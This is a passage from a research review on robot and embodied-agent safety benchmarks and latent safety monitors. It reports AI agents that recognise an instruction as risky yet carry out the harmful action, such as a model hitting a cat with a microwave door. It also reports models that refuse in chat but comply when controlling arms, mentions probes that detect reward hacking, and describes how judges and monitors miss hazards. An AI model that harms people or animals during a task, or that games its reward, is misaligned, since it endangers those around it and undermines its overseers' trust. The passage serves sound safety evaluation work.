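The same ratio, R, can show when a safety method reduces harm by making the robot fail at most tasks, safe or unsafe. Suppose one method leaves π0 completing 4% of the safe tasks and 3.6% of the unsafe ones, while another leaves it completing 34% and 5%. Both cut harm by more than 80%, but R stays at 0.90 with the first method and falls to 0.15 with the second. R becomes unreliable when a robot completes very few safe tasks, because a few lucky grasps can change it a lot.

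Completion rates also understate how far the robots went. When the task was to insert an object into an outlet, π0 approached the object in 93% of both safe and unsafe episodes. It reached the critical point in 78% of safe episodes and 80% of unsafe ones, but completed the task in only 47% and 44%. Most incomplete unsafe episodes therefore failed at the last step, probably because the grip slipped or the object was poorly aligned. However, an empty gripper at the slot also counts as reaching the critical point, so this measure is better evidence of where the arm was heading than of physical danger.

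The pair whose dangerous task was to microwave an egg looks like an exception, because all four models had their lowest ratio on it. NORA, for example, completed 15% of the safe episodes and 3% of the unsafe ones. The models might have detected the danger, but an egg may also be harder to grip than the object in the safe version. A third version, with a harmless object of the same size and shape as an egg, would distinguish between these explanations.

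### A judge that mostly reads the instruction

Chen and colleagues tested an external judge, a VLM that can replace the robot's action with a command to hold still. They gave two sizes of judge the image, the instruction or both, and the results show how much of the danger in HazardArena is evident from the instruction.

| Input | 7B judge: unsafe caught | 7B judge: false positives | 32B judge: unsafe caught | 32B judge: false positives |
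|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image and instruction | 86.7% | 15.0% | 83.3% | 13.8% |
| Instruction only | 100% | 30.4% | 91.6% | 25.0% |
| Image only | 100% | 100% | 24.2% | 12.6% |

Given only the instruction, the judges caught nearly all the unsafe cases. Adding the image roughly halved their false positives, but they also missed more unsafe cases. Given only the image, the smaller judge flagged everything, and the larger one flagged unsafe scenes only about twice as often as safe ones. A probe tested on HazardArena therefore needs to be compared with a word-based classifier, just like Karne and Balaji's probes.

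The larger judge would still help π0 considerably. If the judge's errors were independent of the robot's skill, π0 would complete about 31% of the safe tasks and 5.5% of the unsafe ones, and R would fall from 0.91 to 0.18.

Despite its average score, the 32-billion-parameter judge caught none of the hazards that involved property. It allowed the robot to throw a gold ring or an identity card into the bin. Its false-positive rate was highest for fire, apparently because it flagged safe tasks when flames were visible. Chen and colleagues also tried hand-written rules about combinations of objects, such as liquids and electrical devices. The rules stopped every unsafe action, but only because the researchers had written them for the hazards in the test.

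They also trained policies on the refusal trajectories, in which the arm withdraws, and tested π0 on a real arm with and without this training. They ran 100 trials per instruction across five groups of tasks, each with two safe instructions and one unsafe one. The props included a soft mannequin in place of a baby, an unlit cigarette, and a power strip with no mains power.

Real robot arms often fail, so an experimenter also noted from video whether the arm started the dangerous movement before stalling, or did part of the task, such as laying a utensil on the power strip. Chen and colleagues count a low rate of completed harm as refusal only if the arm also rarely started the movement. This standard is sensible for any policy that can't refuse in words, and especially for this one, because they found that its refusals depended on surface patterns when the two versions were similar.

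### Recognizing a danger and acting on it

*Look Before You Jump In* (Chang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduced *LBJ-Bench*, a benchmark of 91 hazardous and 12 harmless household scenes in simulation. In 34 of the hazardous scenes, the instruction is ordinary, such as "close the microwave", and only the image shows the danger. The instruction hints at the danger in another 30 and makes it plain in the remaining 27. None of the hazardous tasks can be completed safely, so the robot should not carry them out.

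The simulator checks for harm after every step. To detect a fire hazard, for example, it checks whether the burner is on and a tissue box is resting on it. Three people watched 100 sampled episodes, and their majority judgment matched the simulator's result in 98.

Chang and colleagues tested twelve VLM agents as well as eight VLAs. The agents are general models that choose commands such as "pick", "place" or "refuse" based on camera images. When asked directly, ten of the twelve classified more than 87% of the hazardous instructions as risky. When they controlled the robot, only Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Argon refused in more than 70% of episodes. GPT-6 Luna classified 96% of the instructions as risky but refused in only 13% of episodes and caused harm in 63%. GPT-6 Astra identified closing a microwave near a cat as risky, but when it controlled the robot, it hit the cat with the door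 despite planning to keep clear of it.

The size of this gap is uncertain because the researchers asked the risk question only about hazardous instructions, so an agent that always answered "yes, risky" would score 100%. Asking the same question about the harmless scenes would show how much of the apparent knowledge is a tendency to say yes.

A second study, *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026), found a similar gap with a different measure. It tested seven models on five dangerous tasks, such as putting a lithium power bank into a pot of water. The models refused 73% of requests for written instructions but only 18% to 25% when they controlled a simulated robot. On a real robot, six of the models refused in 18% of 612 trials in which they directed the position of the robot's hands.

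Failure to recognize objects can't fully explain the drop in refusals. Sun and colleagues gave the models a list of the objects on the table. The models refused the power bank task in 68 of 70 samples when asked to write a plan in text as the robot's controller, but never refused it when they had the same list and actual control of the arm. The study used only one wording per task and no harmless versions of the tasks, so it measures the drop in refusals better than it measures overall safety.

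Chang and colleagues looked for the cause in the short notes that agents wrote with their actions. In 49% of harmful episodes, the agent mentioned neither the victim nor the hazard. In 26%, it mentioned one of them but showed no sign of recognizing a danger, and in 16% it saw a danger but went ahead. In the rest, it misidentified something. The agents caused harm most often in the poisoning category (61% of episodes), where an action such as placing medicine within a baby's reach looks harmless.

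The notes come after the actions in each reply, so they may leave out something the model represented internally. Researchers could check this with a probe in agents with public weights, but they would have to train the probe on hidden states recorded while the agent acts. A probe trained on answers to "is this risky?" might rely on a signal that the question itself produces. A reminder that people and animals in the images are living beings raised refusals from 27% to 37%, which suggests that some of the knowledge is present but often unused.

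### Why the VLAs caused little harm

The VLAs mostly caused little harm because they could rarely do the tasks; they almost never refused by holding still. When Chang and colleagues fine-tuned three of them on 540 harmless demonstrations with the same types of objects and movements, the models became more skilled and caused harm more often.

| VLA | Harm before fine-tuning | Harm after | Harmless scenes completed before | Harmless scenes completed after |
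|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 1.1% | 11.0% | 0% | 16.7% |
| π0 | 2.0% | 13.8% | 0% | 33.3% |
| π0.5 | 19.0% | 34.6% | 19.4% | 38.9% |

This agrees with HazardArena, although the measure of skill is rough. The 12 harmless scenes aren't individually matched to the 91 hazardous ones. π0.5 had only 36 runs on the harmless scenes, and it went from completing 7 to completing 14. OpenVLA had only 12 runs and succeeded in two after fine-tuning.

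VLAs and VLM agents both caused the most harm when the danger was visible only in the image, but probably for different reasons. The agents refused less often in those scenes. The VLAs were more likely to succeed at the instructions, such as "turn on the stove", because these were closer to their training tasks. Without a measure of skill, a VLA's failure to carry out an openly harmful instruction could easily be mistaken for caution.

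Chang and colleagues also tested a version of π0.5 that had received safety training on data from *LIBERO-Safety* (2026), a benchmark with 19,700 demonstrations in which the robot avoids collisions. This version caused harm in 20.9% of hazardous episodes, slightly more than the ordinary π0.5. In the category that includes collisions, its harm rate was 47%, compared with 21% for the ordinary model.

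The model was trained to avoid collisions, but the benchmark tests a different kind of safety. The training shows the arm how to avoid obstacles on its way to a goal. In the benchmark, reaching the goal itself causes the harm, for example by closing a door on a puppy, so a model that has become better at closing doors would do worse.

### One scene, two instructions

*GuardianBench* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) pairs each of 1,512 generated household scenes with one safe instruction and one unsafe one, so the picture stays the same and only the instruction changes. One living room scene contains a candle, a lighter and curtains. Lighting the candle on the coffee table is safe, but lighting it and placing it on the windowsill could set fire to the curtains, even though neither the picture nor the instruction is dangerous by itself.

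The main measure is pair accuracy, the share of scenes for which a model gets both verdicts right. A model that approves everything or rejects everything gets half of the individual verdicts right, but its pair accuracy is zero. The same is true of any classifier that uses only the image.

Across the 13 models in the main comparison, average pair accuracy was 24.1%, close to the 25% expected if each verdict were a coin toss. But the verdicts weren't random. The models gave both instructions the same verdict in 70.0% of scenes, usually approving both, and reversed the correct verdicts in 5.9%. When the two verdicts differed, they were therefore right about four times in five. This suggests that the models had some useful information about the danger but that their threshold for calling an instruction unsafe was too high.

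Lu and colleagues moved that bar by training the final verdict directly. For an input $x$, let

$$z(x) = \log p(\text{Unsafe}\mid x) - \log p(\text{Safe}\mid x).$$

A positive $z$ means the model favors "Unsafe". The extra loss raises $z$ for unsafe instructions and lowers it for safe ones, alongside ordinary reinforcement learning on the written answers. Together, they raised the pair accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 27.7% to 90.8%, compared with 74.3% from reinforcement learning alone. Both supervise the output rather than the hidden states, but the same pairs could be used to train a probe on those states.

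The test pairs came from the same dataset as the training pairs, so the 90.8% may not hold for new kinds of hazard. Subtle cues in the wording could also give away some answers. Judges given only the text of the instructions found nearly all of them harmless, but those judges had not trained on this dataset. A word-based classifier trained on it might learn, for example, that "windowsill" usually means danger.

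GuardianBench measures whether a model can judge an instruction in a scene, and it involves no robot actions. The agents that controlled robots showed that a correct judgement may not lead to a refusal. The models tested in GuardianBench, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, are also older than the leading agents in LBJ-Bench.

### Questions from hospital reports

The ASIMOV benchmarks also test a model's judgement without having it act, but many of their dangers come from real injuries. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) used reports from US emergency departments to write situations and possible instructions. A model has to decide whether each instruction is undesirable. One undesirable instruction is to leave a freshly mopped school corridor without a warning sign.

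Sermanet and colleagues also generated images of dangerous scenes, but noticed that a reader could often classify the instructions without looking at the images. So they added a smaller set of photographs with instructions that can be classified only by looking at the picture. For example, "place finger under this" may be harmless or dangerous depending on what "this" is.

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) presents the second version, which has 319 written scenarios, 287 short generated videos and 164 images with rules about what a particular robot can handle. The best models of September 2025 identified the likely injury in about 92% of the written scenarios. They were less accurate about what a proposed action would do, with a top score of 74%. GPT-5 was 40 percentage points less accurate at recognizing risks in videos than in text.

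Each video is also labeled with the last moment at which a humanoid robot could have prevented the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimate of that moment was within half a second of the human label in 56% of videos. Such labels could be useful for monitors that read hidden states during movement, since even an accurate alarm is too late after that moment.

The images test whether a model follows a rule such as "I cannot lift objects over 20kg" when it points to objects the robot can handle. A response counts as a violation if any point lands on a forbidden object. Models broke the rules in 39% to 75% of cases. A model that points at nothing would have a violation rate of zero, so when Jindal and colleagues trained a model to follow the rules, they checked that its general pointing accuracy had not dropped.

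### What a fair test should report

These results suggest five things to report for any method that works on hidden states. The table shows how far each benchmark covers them.

| What to report | HazardArena | LBJ-Bench | GuardianBench | ASIMOV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm given ability | Yes, from matched tasks | Roughly, from 12 harmless scenes | No actions | No actions |
| Success on harmless near-twins | Yes | Similar tasks, but few exact twins | Verdicts only | Some verdicts |
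| False refusals | Yes for the judge, less clearly for VLAs | Part of the failures on harmless scenes | Safe instructions judged unsafe | Some safe instructions judged undesirable |
| Held-out hazard types | Possible with 7 types | Possible with 6 types | Possible with 14 types | Possible by type of injury |
| Physical outcome | Simulator and real-robot video | Simulator | No | No |

To measure how much a safety method reduces harm, researchers should compare the same policy with and without the method, in situations where the policy is able to do the task. The safe and unsafe versions of a task in HazardArena share starting positions, so researchers could first find the positions from which the original policy completes the safe version. They could then measure how often it completes the unsafe version from those positions, with and without the method. This would exclude most episodes in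 which the robot would have failed anyway.

Some tests, such as SAFE-Dict's on Libero-Harm, use success on ordinary tasks as the control, which is too easy. Researchers should separately report results for harmless cases that closely resemble harmful ones. A false-positive rate of 14% on these cases may be tolerable if a household robot rarely meets them, but the same rate on everyday instructions would make the robot useless.

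Researchers also need to count false refusals separately from other failures. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 75% of LBJ-Bench's harmless scenes, so it wrongly refused at most 25%, but some of those failures may have been failed grasps. Because a VLA doesn't explain its actions, researchers can compare how often the arm approaches the object, reaches the critical point and finishes. A method is causing false refusals if it makes the arm stay away from harmless objects, and damaging the arm's skill if the arm approaches as often as before but drops more things.

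The physical outcome should include harm after the robot stops or changes course, such as the dropped bottles in the takeover tests. Simulators capture only part of this outcome. LBJ-Bench doesn't simulate heat or breakage, so it can detect a tissue box resting on a lit burner but not whether the box catches fire.

Held-out hazard types require the most change to how researchers train and test these methods. The judge that missed every property hazard and the rules that caught everything they were written for show that an average over familiar hazards is not enough. With HazardArena, a developer could train a probe and set its threshold on six of the seven hazard types, test it on the seventh, and repeat this until each type has been left out once. The lowest of the seven scores would be a better guide than the average to how the probe might handle a hazard that nobody had listed.

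## Does learned safety carry over to other robots?

Almost every safety method described so far was trained and tested on one robot. A company that sells five different arms would want to avoid provoking and labeling dangerous episodes on each one, but it may have to if the safety method is closely tied to the robot's body.

### What a new body changes

Robots differ in their number of joints, reach, gripper, camera positions and action format. In *Robot-to-Robot Transfer of Public VLA Checkpoints*, Hwang, Seo and Won (2026) tested five VLAs in LIBERO, changing such features one at a time while keeping the tasks and model weights the same. The table gives successes out of 120 for three of the models.

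| Set-up | π0.5 | GR00T N1.7 | OpenVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original robot (Franka Panda) | 108 | 113 | 96 |
| Different arm (UR5e), same gripper | 88 | 99 | 37 |
| Same arm, different gripper (Robotiq Hand-E) | 3 | 20 | 1 |
| Base turned by 15° | 25 | 55 | 18 |
| Base turned by 15°, commands corrected | 110 | 113 | 87 |

Changing the gripper lowered success rates far more than changing the arm did, and a change in the gripper's appearance alone could cause a large drop. Making the original gripper look like another model without changing its mechanics cut π0.5's successes from 82 to 2 out of 100. Giving it the other model's mechanics but keeping its original appearance cut them to 35. GR00T was more sensitive to the mechanics. A monitor that reads π0.5's hidden states depends on the same camera images, so a new gripper could disrupt it too.

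The turned base matters because these three models output movements relative to the hand's current position. With the base turned 15°, a command to move 10 cm to the left also moves the hand about 2.6 cm forwards or backwards. A trained withdrawal from danger would be misdirected in the same way. Hwang and colleagues corrected this without retraining by making six short test movements to estimate a matrix $M$ that maps commands to actual movement on the new robot. They then multiplied each movement command by $M^{-1}M_0$, where $M_0$ is the same matrix for the original robot.

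A model's understanding of instructions seems to carry over to a new robot better than its skill in performing them. In *Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control for Multi-Task Manipulation* (2026), π0.5 ran on a real robot whose hardware differed from its training set-up. It reached for the requested object in 70% to 80% of simple picking trials but never grasped one. Transfer can also fail completely. *LAP* (2026) reports that OpenVLA and the base version of π0.5 produced no meaningful movements on any of the unfamiliar robots tested.

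### Why safety can't ignore the body

Researchers often make skills transferable by hiding the differences between robots. *Cloak* (2026) masks the gripper in the camera image. When its model moved from a gripper to a robotic hand, its average score fell from 88.0 to 81.8, while that of a standard π0.5 fell from 89.3 to 54.4. In *Cross-Hand Latent Representation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) gave four robotic hands a shared latent action space, with a separate encoder and decoder for each hand. Training aligned the fingertips, so that one latent vector produces a similar pinch on every hand. The model's average success rate over ten real tasks was 72%, compared with 32% for a π0 trained on the same data without the shared space.

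Another common approach is to have the model output positions for the robot's hand, which are then converted into joint angles for each arm. In *VLMs are Native Action Models* (2026), a model trained on a six-joint arm succeeded 63.9% of the time on that arm and 62.2% on a seven-joint arm. But two arms can follow the same hand path with their elbows in different places, and one elbow may hit a shelf that the other misses. A representation that leaves out the robot's body therefore doesn't contain enough information to determine whether a movement is safe.

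Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) hypothesise in *CrossSafe* that all robots notice obstacles and decide to avoid them in much the same way, and differ only in the movements they use to avoid them. If so, different robots could share one safety classifier, provided its latent space describes both the scene and the robot's body.

### Looking ahead with a safety margin

CrossSafe's classifier is based on Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory for finding states from which failure has become unavoidable. It starts with a margin, here the distance between the robot and an obstacle, which is negative when they overlap. The value of a latent state $z$ is the smallest margin the robot will ever reach if it acts as safely as possible from then on:

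$$V(z) = \min\big(\text{margin}(z),\; \max_a V(z')\big),$$

where $z'$ is the state that follows action $a$. A negative value means that no sequence of actions can prevent a collision.

Suppose an arm moving towards a carton of juice can be in one of three states: "far", "near" or "contact". From "far", it can stay there or advance to "near". From "near", a light arm can still return to "far", but a heavy arm is moving too fast to stop, so every action leads to "contact". Neither arm can leave "contact".

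| State | Margin | Value for the heavy arm | Value for the light arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far | 10 cm | 10 | 10 |
| Near | 3 cm | −1 | 3 |
| Contact | −1 cm | −1 | −1 |

Applying the formula repeatedly to the margins until nothing changes gives the values. For the heavy arm, "near" becomes $\min(3, -1) = -1$, while "far" stays at $\min(10, \max(10, -1)) = 10$ because the arm can stay put. A filter that checked only the current distance would let the heavy arm advance, since 3 cm is still a gap. The Hamilton-Jacobi filter blocks that move for the heavy arm but allows it for the light arm. Because the scene is the same for both, the filter needs information about which arm is in use.

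A robot has far too many possible states for a table, so CrossSafe trains a neural network, called a critic, to estimate the values. Its training target is slightly different:

$$y = (1-\gamma)\,\text{margin}(z) + \gamma\,\min\big(\text{margin}(z),\; \max_a V(z')\big), \qquad \gamma = 0.9.$$

The extra term helps training converge to a single solution, but it also makes the filter overestimate safety when a collision is further ahead. Suppose the heavy arm can no longer avoid the carton but keeps a 3 cm margin until contact. Its value is +0.08 three steps before contact, −0.24 at two steps and −0.6 at one. The filter would therefore let the arm continue until two steps before contact, or 0.08 seconds at CrossSafe's 25 steps per second. This could explain some of the collisions that remained in the tests.

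### How CrossSafe represents different arms

CrossSafe takes its latent state from HoloBrain-0, a pretrained VLA with frozen weights. HoloBrain-0 turns colour and depth images into vectors with known positions in space, and produces another vector for each moving link of the robot. Tabbara and colleagues add 16 numbers to each link's vector, including the link's velocity, its orientation and its position relative to the arm's total reach. An attention layer then combines each link's vector with information from the scene, taking into account the distance and direction of each part of the scene.

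The critic scores every link for a proposed action and combines the scores with a smooth version of the minimum, so a low score for one link, such as the elbow, can be enough to block the action. If the combined score is negative, a second network replaces the action with a safer one. That network outputs one joint movement per link, so the same weights can control arms with six or seven joints.

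The test used five two-armed robots and five tasks in simulation, such as stacking bowls and putting bread in a basket. An ordinary motion planner controlled the robots instead of the VLA, and the researchers placed a drink carton in the robot's path without giving the planner any information about it. They trained a filter on four of the robots, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this with each robot held out once. For the third column, they trained each filter on the test robot and three others. All figures are percentages of episodes.

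| Robot | Collisions, no filter | Collisions, robot included in training | Collisions, robot held out | Success, no filter | Success, robot held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piper | 51.6 | 29.3 | 56.0 | 26.8 | 29.2 |
| Franka Panda | 66.0 | 57.1 | 60.4 | 40.4 | 45.2 |
| ARX-X5 | 75.2 | 42.5 | 40.0 | 32.8 | 30.0 |
| UR5 | 61.2 | 56.9 | 48.4 | 37.2 | 38.8 |
| Aloha-AgileX | 66.4 | 13.3 | 44.4 | 24.0 | 4.0 |
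| Average | 64.1 | 39.8 | 49.8 | 32.2 | 29.4 |

On average, the filter prevented some collisions on robots it hadn't trained on, but half of the episodes still included one. Part of the improvement on Aloha-AgileX came from sacrificing task performance, since its success rate fell to 4%. Across the other robots, the filter lowered the average collision rate from 63.5% to 51.2% while success stayed about the same, which is better evidence that safety carried over.

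Tabbara and colleagues consider the Franka Panda the clearest test because it has seven joints per arm, while the other robots have six. Its collision rate fell by only 5.6 percentage points over 250 episodes. This drop could be due to chance, and so could the increase on Piper. But when they removed the added link features, the spatial attention or both, the filter did worse on the Franka, with collision rates of 66% to 79%. These changes made little difference to the average across all held-out robots.

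Training on more robots may help. Filters trained on one robot had an average collision rate of 54.4% on other robots, compared with 49.8% for filters trained on four. Training on one robot gave about two-thirds of the benefit of training on four. The 4.6-point difference is smaller than the spread of about 8 points among the filters in each group. The four-robot filters also began with four times as many recorded episodes, so some of their advantage may come from the amount of data rather than its variety.

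The held-out robots were new to the filter, but HoloBrain-0 may have seen them in its own training. Speed is another limitation, since the complete calculation takes 73 milliseconds on the GPU used and a control step lasts 40. A simulation can be paused until the calculation finishes, but a real arm would need faster hardware or less frequent checks.

### Recalculating safety for each robot

Engineers can also prevent collisions on a new arm without training a model for safety. *X-Safe* (Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) uses the robot's geometry file and a simulator's collision checker. Its filter samples about 1,000 joint positions around the current one and cuts away those that would collide. It repeats this until a statistical test gives 99.5% confidence that at most 2% of the remaining region is unsafe. It then shortens the policy's next movement to keep it within that region,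 or moves the arm towards the region's centre if it runs out of attempts.

On a simulated Franka, the filter reduced the share of time spent in collision from 31.3% to 0.04%, but task success fell from 73.3% to 66.4%. On a real xArm7, the robot touched an obstacle or the table in all 25 runs without the filter and in none of the 25 runs with it, while task success fell from 52% to 44%.

*EmbodiSteer* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) uses the robot's geometry while generating a movement. Its policy learns only how the hand should move. While removing noise from a planned movement, the method converts each intermediate result into joint angles for the robot in use and nudges the whole arm away from obstacles. Across nine simulated arms, the collision rate fell by 46.1 percentage points and the success rate rose by 28.5 points. On two real arms in tight spaces, the collision rate fell by 90 points.

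These results come from different tasks and different ways of counting collisions, so they can't be compared directly with CrossSafe's. Still, recalculation looks like the better choice when the system knows where the obstacles are. CrossSafe has the advantage of working from camera images, without needing a list of objects when it runs.

### Sharing predictions but not limits

*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026) combines a learned predictor with fixed limits for each robot. The predictor estimates the latent states that would follow from each of 16 candidate action chunks, up to two seconds ahead. It also receives an embodiment vector, a short list of numbers that represents the robot's joints, shape, motor limits and stopping distance. Small networks called risk heads then estimate task progress, the uncertainty of the prediction, and the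 chances of colliding, getting stuck or failing.

A weighted sum of these estimates ranks the candidates. Before the robot moves, a separate shield rejects any candidate that breaks a hard limit, such as one that leaves the robot too little room to stop, regardless of its risk score. The shield has no learned parameters. Zhong and colleagues argue that a door swings the same way whichever robot opens it, so robots can share a predictor. But a model that learns stopping distances from several robots may predict an intermediate distance, which could be dangerously short for the heaviest robot.

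They also trained the risk heads to be calibrated, so that if a head assigns a 0.7 chance of collision to 100 actions, about 70 of them should collide. The calibration loss reduced the average gap between predicted and actual collision rates from 0.14 to 0.04, while AUROC barely changed, from 0.87 to 0.88. Their main safety figure, the share of collisions missed, is harder to interpret. They set each method's threshold to catch 90% of collisions on validation data, so random guessing should have missed about 10% on the test data, but they report that it missed 88%.

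In simulation, the shield did most of the work of preventing collisions:

| Method | Success | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 54% | 18% |
| Shield only | 55% | 4% |
| Learned ranking only | 59% | 9% |
| Both | 62% | 3% |

However, these tests don't show that the predictor transfers between robots. All of them ran in LIBERO, which uses a single Franka Panda, so the embodiment vector presumably never changed. Zhong and colleagues planned a comparison with several robots but did not run it. They also warn that a new robot configuration can undo the calibration, so a score of 0.7 on one arm may not mean the same thing on another.

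### Would a detector of harmful intent transfer?

CrossSafe and the methods compared with it here deal with collisions. Searches of research preprints in December 2026 found no test of whether a harmful-intent detector trained on one robot works on another.

The closest evidence is about task failure, and most of it comes from monitors outside the policy. *FailSafe* (2025) trained a VLM to correct failures on a Franka, then used it with OpenVLA-OFT on an xArm 6, where success at stacking a cube rose from 56% to 76%. *FPC-VLA* (2025) moved a similar supervisor from a Google robot to a WidowX and attributes its good results partly to asking about the task in words instead of using joint readings. *ActProbe* (2026) moved a detector from GR00T to π0.5 within the same simulator, and its AUROC on π0.5 was only 0.58 to 0.70.

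Detecting harmful intent might transfer to other robots more easily than avoiding collisions. A harmful request, such as one to burn a cat, has the same wording for any arm, and a probe can read the backbone's representations before the action head converts them into joint movements. If a laboratory puts the same VLA on a new arm without retraining it, only the camera images and joint readings change. In tests by Hwang and colleagues, a new arm had little effect on GR00T's wrist-camera features (cosine distance of 0.004 from the originals).

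Engineers usually fine-tune a VLA for each robot, which can change how the backbone encodes intent. Suppose a harmful reason shifts two numbers in the latent representation h by (2, 0) on the first robot, and a probe reads only the first number. If fine-tuning for a second robot turns this shift into (0, 2), the old probe would no longer detect it, though a new probe could. Freezing the backbone and training only a new action head would avoid this problem.

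Karne and Balaji trained a new probe for each model, so the drop they measured after robot training may understate the problem. A probe trained on one model and reused on another could perform worse.

Moving a model from chat to robot control can affect its safety, as can moving it to a different robot. Two of the models that Sun and colleagues tested refused 76% and 100% of harmful requests in text but none in 201 trials on the real robot. A probe trained on chat requests may not carry over to robot control either.

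The movements a robot makes to refuse a task also have to suit that robot. When Chen and colleagues trained π0 to withdraw from dangerous tasks on a real Franka arm, it completed 0.4% of them, compared with 39.6% without this training. Its success rate on safe tasks stayed about the same, at 47.4% and 46.0%. But they tested only that arm, and the withdrawals recorded on it might not be safe or even possible on an arm with a different reach.

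Researchers could test this directly by fine-tuning the same VLA for two robots and giving both models matched requests, such as the dinner and cat versions of the stove task. They would train a probe on the first model, then try it on the second alongside a new probe trained on that model. If only the new probe worked, fine-tuning would have changed how the signal is represented without destroying it. A text-only classifier would again be a useful comparison, because its answer to a request doesn't depend on the robot.

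## When do latent safety classifiers fail?

A text-only classifier is also the first baseline for a probe on a single robot, because the probe may have learned vocabulary instead of intent. That could still explain Karne and Balaji's near-perfect probes on language models.

### Words in place of intent

A probe can lower its training loss by using any pattern that separates harmful examples from harmless ones, including single words. A probe that relies on such words will miss a plan to hurt someone if the plan is phrased in words that weren't in its training data.

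Researchers can rule out the simplest shortcut with vocabulary-matched controls, harmful and harmless requests built from the same words. Karne and Balaji have a task in which the robot puts a wine bottle on top of a cabinet, and in some versions the speaker's son may drink from it. A matched set for that task could look like this:

| What the speaker says about the son, who drinks whatever he can reach | "Put the bottle on the cabinet" | "Put the bottle on the shelf" |
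|---|---|---|
| "He can reach the cabinet but not the shelf" | Harmful | Harmless |
| "He can reach the shelf but not the cabinet" | Harmless | Harmful |

In each column, the two requests contain exactly the same words in a different order. A bag-of-words classifier has to give them the same score, so its AUROC within a column is 0.5. A phrase such as "reach the cabinet" doesn't help either, since it is harmful with one command and harmless with the other. A linear probe can classify all four requests correctly only if the network has already combined the two facts in h.

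A control task checks whether a probe for harm is only recognizing words. Researchers keep the hidden states but replace the harm labels with arbitrary ones tied to words. For example, they flip a coin for each person or animal in the stories, and every request about the dog gets the label from the dog's coin. The network can't have represented these labels, because they mean nothing, so a probe that predicts them must be recognizing words. Researchers then compare the probe's accuracy on the two sets of labels. If it scores 98% on harm and 95% on the coin flips, the harm score is very weak evidence that the network represents harm. If it scores only 60% on the coin flips, vocabulary is a less likely explanation for the harm score. Small probes usually have a larger gap between the two scores than big ones because they can memorize less.

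### A favourable case from language-model agents

Jiao and Anderson (2026), in *Agent Safety from Within*, used a strict control of this kind on language-model agents, which act by calling software tools. Each tool comes with a schema that describes what it does and what inputs it takes. They selected pairs of recorded episodes with identical messages and final actions, but in one episode of each pair, the call was unsafe because the called tool's schema had lost some information.

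Jiao and Anderson then measured how often the unsafe episode in each pair got the higher score. The outputs of three guard models did no better than chance, but a direction in the guards' hidden states ranked up to 94% of the pairs correctly. In general language models, a direction in the hidden states ranked up to 98% correctly. Accuracy fell to near chance when they removed the same information from the schema of a tool that the agent never called, so the hidden states didn't merely reflect that a description had become shorter.

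Their detector, TACIT, feeds the record of a complete episode to a frozen language model and applies a linear probe to the hidden states of one layer. A refined version combines several layers. They trained it on episodes from six safety benchmarks and compared it with released guards. The scores below are macro-F1, averaged over the benchmarks. F1 combines precision (the share of alarms that are right) with recall (the share of cases caught), and macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the safe and unsafe classes.

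| Detector | New episodes from the six benchmarks | Each benchmark left out of training in turn |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDoG, the best guard | 62.3 | 61.1 |
| Linear probe on Qwen3-4B | 80.7 | 62.6 |
| Linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B | 81.6 | 58.3 |
| Several layers of Qwen3-4B | 86.2 | 65.7 |
| Several layers of Llama-3.1-8B | 85.4 | 63.5 |

The guards were not trained on these benchmarks' training episodes, so the first column favours the probes. Full fine-tuning of the same language models on the same data is a fairer comparison within that column, and the refined version did about as well. It also takes little compute. The linear probe on Qwen3-4B has 5,121 trainable parameters, and TACIT took 40 milliseconds to produce a verdict, compared with 215 for Qwen3Guard.

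The second column is a better guide to how the probes would handle new dangers, and their lead over the guards there is small. The plain probe on Llama did worse than the best guard. On TraceSafe, the benchmark that supplied the schema pairs, the plain probe on Qwen scored 77.5 after training on similar episodes and 41.7 without it, so much of what the probes learned was evidently specific to each benchmark. Still, reading hidden states beat reading the guards' verdicts in most of these comparisons. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports that probes can also detect when an agent is cheating to earn its training reward.

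TACIT passes records of an agent's episodes through a separate, unmodified language model and probes that model rather than the agent. One of its six benchmarks contains episodes from five other agents, including GPT-4o. A probe on the robot model π0.5, by contrast, can use only the information that remains after robot training. Engineers could copy TACIT's arrangement by running the original VLM, PaliGemma, alongside the robot model and probing that instead, which would require a second forward pass. Karne and Balaji's results suggest this would help, but not enough. Their probe on PaliGemma flagged 25% of implied-harm requests, compared with 12% for the probe on π0.5.

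A probe that has learned to detect one kind of danger may not detect another. A tool-using agent's record describes in text what the user asked, what each tool does and what the agent did with it, whereas a robot's record consists mostly of images and movements. Grant and colleagues found that the vision-language parts of VLAs encode the goal of a task, while the action parts encode how the robot's state changes. A single layer is therefore unlikely to work for detecting both harmful intent and unsafe motion. Jiao and Anderson found a similar separation within text: the directions for unsafe tool use and for openly harmful content were almost at right angles, and each was worse at ranking the other's pairs.

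TACIT's main tests also score complete episodes. That is fine for an audit, but a robot has to stop before the pan falls.

For implied harm in robot instructions, the ranking of guards and probes was reversed, with WildGuard ahead of the probe on π0.5. Hidden states are a better source of safety information than a guard's output when the network has kept the relevant information.

### Facts that never reach the network

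Sometimes the information was never there. A VLA computes h from its inputs $x$, which are the images, the instruction and perhaps the joint positions. If two situations produce the same $x$, they produce the same h, and every classifier on h gives them the same score. In terms of information theory, with $Y$ standing for whether the act is harmful,

$$I(Y; h) \le I(Y; x).$$

The hidden state can't contain more information about harm than the inputs did.

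A latent safety classifier can't detect a hazard that the robot's inputs don't reveal. Suppose 1,000 households ask a robot to make a peanut butter sandwich, and in ten of them the person who will eat it has a severe allergy that nobody mentions. If the kitchens look alike and the requests are worded the same way, the best possible classifier assigns every request a 1% risk. It can only allow all the sandwiches or refuse them all, and more training data won't help it tell the dangerous requests from the safe ones.

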